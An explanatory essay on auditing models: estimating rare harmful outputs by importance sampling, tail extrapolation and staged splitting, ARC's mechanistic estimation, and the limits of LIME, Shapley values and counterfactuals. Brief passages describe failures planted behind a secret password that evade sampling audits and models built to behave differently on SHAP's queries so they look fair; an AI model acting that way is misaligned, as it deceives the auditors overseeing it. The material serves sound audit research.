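Quantiles of a model's outputs are also easy to estimate from samples. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with 10,000 samples there is a 95% chance that the sampled share of outputs below a threshold is within 1.4 percentage points of the true share, for all thresholds at once. When it is, the sample median lies between about the 48.6th and 51.4th percentiles of the true distribution. But this margin is too wide to help with the worst 1 in 10,000 outputs, which make up only 0.01% of the distribution.

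For an output with a small probability p, its frequency in n samples estimates p with a relative error of about 1/√(np). Estimating p to within 10% therefore takes about 100/p samples, which is about 1,000 for an output that occurs one time in ten and about 100 million for one that occurs one time in a million.

### What sampling misses

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 inputs and sees no failures. If the failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and for n samples without a failure it is about 3/n. A bound of 3 in 10,000 may be low enough for a tool that a firm uses a thousand times, but over 100 million uses it allows about 30,000 failures. Reducing that to 3 failures would take 100 million samples without a failure.

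The bound also assumes that the uses come from the same distribution as the samples. A failure that is rare in the samples can become common in use if people search for inputs that cause it.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that an event with probability much lower than 1/n almost never appears in n samples, so its sampled frequency can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Guessing zero without any queries is more accurate whenever the event's probability p is below 1/n, because the guess has a squared error of p², while sampling has an expected squared error of about p/n.

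### Importance sampling

One remedy is to draw inputs from a different distribution, under which failures are common, and then correct for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the real input distribution.

1. Choose a new distribution q(x) that favours inputs likely to cause the failure.
2. Draw n inputs from q and query the model on each.
3. Record p(x)/q(x) for each input that causes the failure and 0 for every other input.
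4. Average the recorded numbers.

The average is correct in expectation because

P(failure) = E_p[1_fail(x)] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1_fail(x)]

where 1_fail(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. The identity holds as long as q gives some probability to every input that causes the failure.

Suppose a model has twenty independent yes/no inputs, each equal to 1 with probability 1/10, and fails when six particular inputs all equal 1. The failure rate is one in a million. If we instead draw those six inputs as fair coin flips, one sample in 64 fails on average, and we weight each failure by (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064. Dividing this weight by 64 gives the true failure rate of one in a million. With 10,000 queries the relative error is about 8%, and direct sampling would need about 160 million queries to match it.

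But someone who doesn't know which six inputs matter might draw all twenty by coin flip. Failures would be just as common, but their weights would vary so much that the same accuracy would take about 1,000 times as many queries. The calculation needs only queries and the two sets of probabilities. The hard part is finding a good q, which researchers usually do by looking inside the model.

Wu and Hilton's experiment is the starting point for most later work on language models. They used three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, in which each token was independent of the others. The rare event was the model ranking a chosen token as the most likely next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs, then picked 256 target tokens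 with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls, so direct sampling would usually have produced no examples of the event.

They compared four methods:

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit. It then makes the helpful tokens more likely, still drawing each position independently.
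- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit. It can find combinations, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens match.
- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** doesn't search for inputs that produce the target. It records the model's last activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. From n samples this gives n² artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target.
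- **Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD)** treats the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit as roughly normal, and reads the probability from the tail of the fitted curve.

The penalty for an error was p/q̂ − ln(p/q̂) − 1, where p is the true probability and q̂ is the estimate. It depends only on the ratio, so a tenfold underestimate gets the same penalty at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. Many raw estimates were zero, which would make the penalty infinite, so Wu and Hilton first fitted a correction curve to each method's estimates. Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD, which was barely better than the best constant guess. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't represent.

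None of the four works from the model's text alone. GLD needs logits, and the others need gradients or activations.

The experiment covered only single tokens after random text. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The researchers alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 answers sampled directly from the original model would include no harmful answer about 95% of the time. But altering activations requires access to the model's internals.

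### Extrapolating the tail

If near-failures become more serious in a regular way as the sample grows, an auditor can extrapolate the trend beyond the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model may refuse a prompt most of the time but occasionally give a harmful answer. The prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that an answer sampled from the model shows the behaviour in question. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

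Their forecast works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Follow the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score there back to a probability.

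Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, motivates the straight line. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold is approximately linear in the threshold. Suppose −ln p is 10 for the prompt at the top 1% and 8 for the one at the top 0.1%, so that the elicitation probabilities p are about 0.005% and 0.03%. If the straight line holds, −ln p is multiplied by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. At one prompt in 100,000, −ln p is therefore 5.12, which gives a forecast elicitation probability of 0.6%.

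Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts about the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. To save computation, the main tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

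The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method usually gives a useful warning, but a developer shouldn't rely on a single forecast. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the one that fitted all the scores.

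Extrapolation needs only queries. If the model returns log-probabilities, one query gives the probability of a specific sentence, and otherwise the auditor can sample many answers to each prompt. In a smaller test of the sampling approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The method assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the extrapolation for at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, where they could still measure the answer directly. They suggest that going to billions of prompts needs only slightly more extrapolation on the plot. That seems optimistic to the extent that the rarest failures come from kinds of prompt absent from a sample of 1,000.

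### Splitting a rare event into stages

A third approach estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more likely ones. If a very long answer has probability 1 in 1,000, an auditor can estimate the probability that an answer is fairly long, then the probability that a fairly long answer is even longer, and so on, and multiply the results.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to models that they can only query. They first need a distribution over prompts in which small steps are possible. They draw 200 independent normal numbers and use the embeddings of a helper language model to turn them into a string of 40 tokens. A small change in the numbers then tends to change only some of the tokens. One of the two behaviours they study is over-generation, an answer of at least 20,000 tokens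 in most of the tests. The procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts and record the length of each answer.
2. Keep the prompts with the 100 longest answers, and make the shortest of these the new threshold.
3. Start a random walk from each of the 100 prompts, changing its numbers slightly and rejecting any step whose answer falls below the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again, which takes 900 new queries.
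4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the answers reach the target length.
5. Multiply the share that reaches the target by 1/10 for each earlier stage.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, four stages were enough:

| Stage | Answers at the start of the stage | Next threshold (tokens) | Share reaching it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any length | 878 | 10% | 0.1 |
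| 2 | At least 878 tokens | 1,719 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | At least 1,719 tokens | 8,118 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | At least 8,118 tokens | 20,000 | 33.5% | 0.000335 |

This took 3,700 queries. The same number of direct samples would contain only about one such answer on average, and often none.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten models with public weights for over-generation and repetitive answers, and two commercial models for over-generation alone. Using the same helper model for all ten public models, they estimated probabilities of over-generation ranging from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which ran past the limit on all 200 prompts it received. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort was 1.3%. In nearly all of its overlong answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole budget, so the user would have seen no text.

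The paper's headline figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" comes from cases in which at least one prompt in ten triggered the behaviour, so ordinary sampling was enough. For rarer behaviour the method needed 1,900 to 3,700 queries. Eshra and colleagues compared it with direct sampling in four cases, with five runs in each. In all four, the average of the five runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval. They make no claim about accuracy for events much rarer than the ones in these comparisons.

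The probabilities also depend heavily on the artificial prompts. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 over-generated on 54.5% of prompts with its own embeddings as the helper, but on only 0.93% with a small Qwen model as the helper. The input-output map was the same in both cases, and only the input distribution changed. The 40 tokens chosen this way need not form a sentence, so neither figure estimates how often real users would see the behaviour. Eshra and colleagues say this, and present the figures as a way to compare models on equal terms.

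Splitting can also work within a single answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, regularly move their sampling budget to the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in the rare event. They identify these answers from the model's internal representations, so the method needs more than queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses stages of increasing score to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the range Wu and Hilton studied. It reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and returns an estimate of zero.

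Splitting and extrapolation both depend on near-failures that an auditor can observe. They will miss a failure that someone has planted behind a secret password if a nearly correct password has no more effect than any other input.

### Replacing samples with structure

Wu and Hilton consider a model that returns the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. But anyone who knows that the model computes this hash can treat its output as random and estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

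Both researchers worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. ARC claims more broadly that knowledge of a model's structure can always match sampling and often beat it. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. A detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and someone who has studied the model and the detector knows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling outputs would take about 10¹⁸ draws, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million in total.

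These figures are rough because a million draws contain each condition only about once. Estimating each probability to within 10% would take about a hundred times more draws, which is still far fewer than 10¹⁸. Whether the conditions are independent matters far more than this imprecision. If the same inputs triggered all three, the probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. Three million samples would probably reveal an overlap that large, since they would contain about three catastrophes. But if all three conditions held together once in a billion draws, the samples would almost certainly contain no catastrophe, and the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ would still be a billion times too low. So we have to learn from the structure that the conditions are independent.

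ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ be a model with weights θ, and let its input have two parts, c and x, both random. The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G with the following property. For any weights θ there is an explanation π, no longer than the weights up to a constant factor, such that for every tolerance ε:

- G takes no more time than 1/ε² runs of the model, up to a constant factor.
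- G is at least as accurate as sampling, on average over c:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

- G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the mean squared error of sampling with 1/ε² draws. The extra input c prevents π from simply containing the answer, because no short explanation can list the answers for every value of c.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, a mechanistic estimator must deduce its answer from the model's structure. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a model takes n yes/no inputs and returns 1 on a hundred random input combinations, while a rough calculation from its structure suggests an average of 0. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no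 further explanation would return 100/2ⁿ, counting only the combinations it had checked.

To explain why such an estimator should keep up with sampling, ARC considers a circuit with 100 yes/no inputs. By a simple calculation, the circuit should return 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that a gap this large can't be a coincidence, so it must have an explanation. For example, parts of the circuit might reuse the same inputs, or only the first ten inputs might matter, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of them. This is a good reason to expect an explanation to exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could find one. ARC therefore also has a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, in about the time training takes.

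The explanation may be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read. ARC wants an algorithm to use it, so success might not give a person anything to reason with. The average output is still a property of the input-output map, and using the network's structure only reduces the computation needed to estimate it.

### Random networks and trained ones

ARC has proved that this works for one family of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a simple function to each result. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output without running it on any input.

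Suppose a single neuron computes max(3x₁ + 4x₂, 0), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is normal with standard deviation 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. This calculation needs no samples, whereas estimating the average to within 0.03 by sampling would take about 10,000.

In a deep network the later sums are only approximately normal, so the algorithm tracks cumulants, which include means, covariances and measures of how far a distribution departs from normal. It passes them through each layer and uses the first cumulant of the final layer as the estimated mean. For networks of fixed depth and width n, Wu and colleagues prove that this method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², whereas sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The theorem covers polynomial activation functions and sufficiently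 small errors.

In tests on networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because ARC hadn't optimised the code.

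The algorithm's advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. Using as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695 with a relative error below 30%. For probabilities that small, sampling is much worse than guessing zero.

However, the method relies on random weights. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the algorithm assumes that activations are close to normally distributed and tracks only the simplest departures from normality. Training can make specific, more complicated departures important, and the algorithm would need extra information specifying which ones to track. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights.

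Later work has mostly continued to study random structures. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) treats problems that have no learned parameters, such as random logical formulas. The public contest that Hilton, Christiano and Wu launched in June (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026) also began with random networks, which had eight hidden layers of width 256.

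ARC also hoped to prove that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling, by a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported on 4 December 2026, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof language Lean. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling, but they consider it weak evidence against that principle.

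Trained networks remain the main obstacle, even at tiny sizes. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, January 2026) reported that the largest network ARC more or less fully understood, from a set of small trained networks, had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but had not fully understood it.

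## Can one prediction be divided among its inputs?

The output distribution describes many cases together, but an applicant usually wants an explanation of their own score. The lender's model gives a score of 6 to an applicant with a steady income, a clean record and a flagged postcode. If the three inputs are independent coin flips, the average score is 2, so the explanation has to account for the other 4 points.

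LIME and Shapley values are widely used to explain individual predictions by querying the model. Both divide the output by giving each input an attribution. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change to the inputs that would have altered the output.

### Fitting a line near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It fits a surrogate that has to be faithful only near one input, which is easier than imitating the whole function. For a text classifier it works as follows:

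1. Make several thousand copies of the text, each with a random set of words removed.
2. Query the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy z the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Choose at most K words, and find the weighted sum g of their presence or absence that minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

The weights in g are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of removing words.

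One classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words unrelated to either topic, such as "Posting" and "Host", a problem the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

For the lender's applicant, suppose we query all eight combinations of inputs once and let D² be the number of inputs that differ from the applicant's. The fitted weights are then 2 + 4p for income, 4p for the record and 0 for the postcode, where p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). With a very wide neighbourhood, income gets 4 and the record gets 2. With σ = 1 they get about 4.9 and 2.9, and with a very narrow neighbourhood they get 6 and 4. In this last case, each weight is the number of points the applicant would lose by losing that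 input alone. The two losses add up to 10, more than the whole score, because each includes the 4 points that need both inputs.

Nothing in f determines the right σ. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, report that local surrogates can give widely varying estimates of importance even for a model with one input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random copies add further uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no line will be faithful if the model bends sharply near the input, and they suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user. This check is useful because the fit can be poor. In the lender's case, the line from the widest neighbourhood predicts 5 for an applicant whose score is 6.

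### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a model, treat the n inputs as players and let v(S) be the average output when we know only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where N is the set of all inputs. In other words, reveal the inputs one at a time in a random order, record how much the average moves when input i appears, and take the mean over all orders.

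With independent inputs, the lender's average is 2 when we know nothing about the applicant, 4 when we know only that they have a steady income, 3 when we know only that their record is clean, and 6 when we know both. If we learn the income first, it adds 2 points and the record then adds 2. If we learn the record first, it adds 1 and the income then adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives income (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 points and the record (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The postcode gets 0 because revealing it never changes the average.

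The functional ANOVA decomposition gives the same numbers. For this applicant, the main effects are +2 for income and +1 for the record, and the interaction is +1. Each share is the main effect plus half the interaction. In general, an interaction is split equally among its inputs, because the average credits it to whichever of them appears last, and each is equally likely to be last. An interaction among three inputs adds a third of its value to each share.

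Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list the conditions that single out Shapley's rule among all ways of dividing v(N) − v(∅):

- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** an input that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if we add two games together, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games.

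Lundberg and Lee (2017) give a similar theorem in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and call the resulting attributions SHAP values. Their version requires that the shares add up to the whole output, that missing inputs get no share, and that an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every set of other inputs. LIME's usual settings can violate the first or third requirement.

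The theorem is correct, but it makes the division look more inevitable than it is. Symmetry and dummy are hard to object to, but additivity is less obvious. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". They also show that if f is the product of d independent inputs, each with mean zero, every input gets exactly f(x)/d. For example, if three inputs have values of 10, 1 and 0.1, each gets 1/3, even if 10 is an unusual value for that input.

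Lundberg and Lee's estimation method, KernelSHAP, turns the calculation into a regression like LIME's. It picks sets of inputs, keeps the applicant's values for those inputs, fills in the others from rows of data, and averages the model's outputs. It then fits a weighted sum to these averages, giving a set of k inputs the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. With ten inputs, a single input has 70 times the weight of a set of five. The fit must also match the average output exactly when no inputs are known, and the applicant's own output when all are. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one of a family of local approximations that also includes LIME. But "local" is a misleading word for KernelSHAP, since it fills in the missing inputs with values from anywhere in the data.

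### Which average to use

So far the lender's inputs have been independent. Now suppose again that applicants live in a flagged postcode exactly when their record is clean. The average output given some known inputs can then be marginal or conditional, and the two differ for this applicant:

| Known inputs | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Income | 4 | 4 |
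| Record | 3 | 3 |
| Postcode | 2 | 3 |
| Income and record | 6 | 6 |
| Income and postcode | 4 | 6 |
| Record and postcode | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 6 | 6 |

Marginal averages still give 2.5, 1.5 and 0. Conditional averages give 8/3 to income and 2/3 each to the record and the postcode, so an input the model doesn't use gets as much credit as one it does.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this a mistake. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the values entered into the model. Real postcodes and repayment records may be linked, but typing a different postcode into a form doesn't change the repayment field. Setting an input is therefore an intervention, and the other inputs should keep their usual joint distribution, which gives the marginal average. This argument has the advantage of requiring no knowledge of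 how the attributes affect each other in the world. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages, but KernelSHAP computes marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right quantity, and that trying to estimate the conditional averages more accurately makes SHAP worse.

The best argument for conditional averages is that they can reveal proxies. If a lender removes a protected attribute from its model but keeps other inputs that predict it, the attribute's marginal share is zero by construction, but its conditional share can be nonzero. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input,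 but it received credit under conditional averages because it is correlated with the inputs. They note that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

Conditional averages also avoid off-support queries, and those queries can be a serious weakness in an audit. Kumar and colleagues describe 2020 work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real inputs. The models behaved differently on the artificial combinations that KernelSHAP submits, so the attributions made them look fair.

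Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional averages depends on the purpose, and they compare them on two tasks. They first trained a logistic regression to predict loan default, ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their population means. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients, and trained a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, to predict it. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because the lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others.

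The first result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model with weights βᵢ and input means μᵢ, the marginal attribution βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is exactly how much the output falls when we set input i to its mean. The second result is more informative, but it concerns the genes rather than the model. For understanding a particular model, marginal averages are the better default, along with a check on how the model behaves on input combinations that don't occur.

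Kumar and colleagues think neither average is satisfactory. They object to the conditional one mainly because it depends on which inputs we list. If we drop the postcode from the explanation but leave the lender's model unchanged, the conditional shares become 2.5 for income and 1.5 for the record. The record's share has more than doubled from 2/3, and it now exceeds the 4/3 that the record and postcode had together. Two auditors could therefore publish different figures for the same decisions because one listed a redundant column.

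*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead counts the effect of setting an input together with its effects on other inputs. In the lender's case, the answer depends on why postcodes and records match. If a clean record leads people to move to a flagged postcode, setting the postcode changes no other input, and the shares are 2.5, 1.5 and 0. If living in the postcode produces the clean record, they are 8/3, 2/3 and 2/3. This explains both sets of numbers, but queries can't establish whether the postcode affects the record or the record affects the postcode.

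### What a share doesn't predict

Rejected applicants often want to know what they should change, and attributions can be a poor guide. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x, the only input, gets a share of +2. The output is already at its maximum there, so increasing x would lower it, although someone might take the positive share as a reason to increase x.

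The same problem occurs with the lender. An applicant with a clean record but no steady income scores 0. With independent inputs, the Shapley values are −2.5 for income and +0.5 for the record. Yet this applicant would score 0 with or without a clean record. The +0.5 comes from averaging over people who do have a steady income.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

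- **Complete:** the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X comes from a chosen baseline distribution.
- **Linear:** if f is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP with marginal averages has both, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to x and multiplies each component of that average by the change in the corresponding input.

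The theorem also needs two assumptions. Suppose we want to know how the output responds when input j moves by up to δ from its current value. First, the input must be able to vary over a somewhat wider interval, and the baseline must give some probability to the part of that interval more than δ away. Second, for any behaviour of interest near x, the set of possible models must include a function that behaves that way near x and is piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this second condition when the behaviour of interest is piecewise linear, but linear models don't.

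Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any number φ, some model has that behaviour near x and gives input j the attribution φ. An increasing model and a decreasing one can therefore receive the same attribution. Now consider any rule that looks only at the attribution and decides between two local behaviours. Let its sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models with the second behaviour, that the rule detects it. Let its specificity be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the rule raises no false alarm. Then

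specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves equality.

The proof is easy for a model with one input, where completeness forces the attribution to be f(x) minus the average output. We can leave f unchanged near x and change it far away until the average, and so the attribution, takes any value we like. With more inputs, linearity allows the same construction with a model that uses only input j.

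This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how often attributions fail in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one input by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They checked whether attributions could predict which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to random on images.

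Some of SHAP's failure in the direction test comes from how the researchers read the attributions. They took a high attribution as a sign that increasing the input would help. But even in a linear model, where the attribution is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), an input with a positive weight has a negative attribution whenever its value is below the mean. Dividing the attribution by xᵢ − μᵢ would recover the weight exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their rule because it matches how people use attributions, so the experiment tests common practice more fairly than it tests the information in the attributions. Dividing by the distance from the mean still wouldn't exempt SHAP from the theorem, which covers every way of reading a single attribution.

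Defenders of Shapley values can also reply that the values explain why this applicant got 6 when the average is 2, not how the model behaves nearby, and that 2.5 and 1.5 remain a reasonable answer. That is true, but few applicants care about the average, and the lender never gives a score of 2 to anyone with a clean record. Changing the baseline is more practical. If it includes only inputs within δ of the applicant's, the theorem's assumptions no longer hold, and the attributions depend on the behaviour that the user wants to know about. An analyst can also plot an input's attributions for thousands of cases, which together contain far more information than the single attribution in the theorem.

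### Asking what would change the output

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model, then querying the model to find out. Suppose we want to know whether the output depends on one input anywhere in a range of length δ. We query random values in the range and report a dependence if any output differs from the original. Any dependence we report is real. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere, and can't change faster than L per unit of input, it must differ from the original over a stretch of length at least ε/L. Each query therefore detects the change with probability at least ε/(Lδ). For ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, this lower bound is 20%, so ten queries find the dependence at least 89% of the time.

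The number of queries needed rises steeply when several inputs can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, with the same ε, L and δ, about 20,000 queries give over 90% sensitivity for ten pixels that might contain a watermark. That takes a lot of compute but is feasible for a small model, whereas a whole photograph would require far too many queries.

Counterfactual explanations apply the same idea to decisions. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom a lender rejects on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. They look for an input x′ that is close to the original x and gives the desired output y′, by solving

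min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In practice they minimise over x′, raise λ and repeat until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For the distance d, they suggest dividing the absolute change in each input by how much that input typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to change only a few inputs, which makes the result easier to communicate.

These explanations depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes to the inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, one student's grade average went from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. When they scaled each input by its spread, the same grade averages moved only to 3.5 and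 2.9, and most of the change was in the exam scores.

In both sets of results, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, and none of those for white students changed race. This is direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged shows only that changing other inputs was enough to alter the prediction, which could still depend on race.

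Suppose the lender approves scores of 4 or more. An applicant with a steady income and a blemished record scores 2, and the counterfactual is that a clean record would lead to approval. An applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean record would need both. The applicant who scores 6 would be rejected after losing either one, and we can report both of these facts without deciding how to split the 4 shared points.

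One query is enough to check a counterfactual, a considerable advantage over attributions. Proving that no smaller change would work takes more queries. With thirty yes/no inputs, it takes 30 queries to rule out every change to one input and another 435 to rule out every change to two. A small change can also be useless to the person who receives it, because it may involve something nobody can alter or produce an input that could never occur. In images, the same optimisation produces adversarial examples, where a barely visible change to the pixels makes the model give a different label. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and they warn against relying on them for images until researchers can better characterise realistic images.

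### The cost of exact Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values from queries alone requires v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets of inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 inputs, which means a million sets, and each set usually needs an average over many queries. In their experiments with tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 sets and 100 rows, or 50,000 queries for each explanation. One can instead sample random orders of the inputs and average the changes in v as each input is added.

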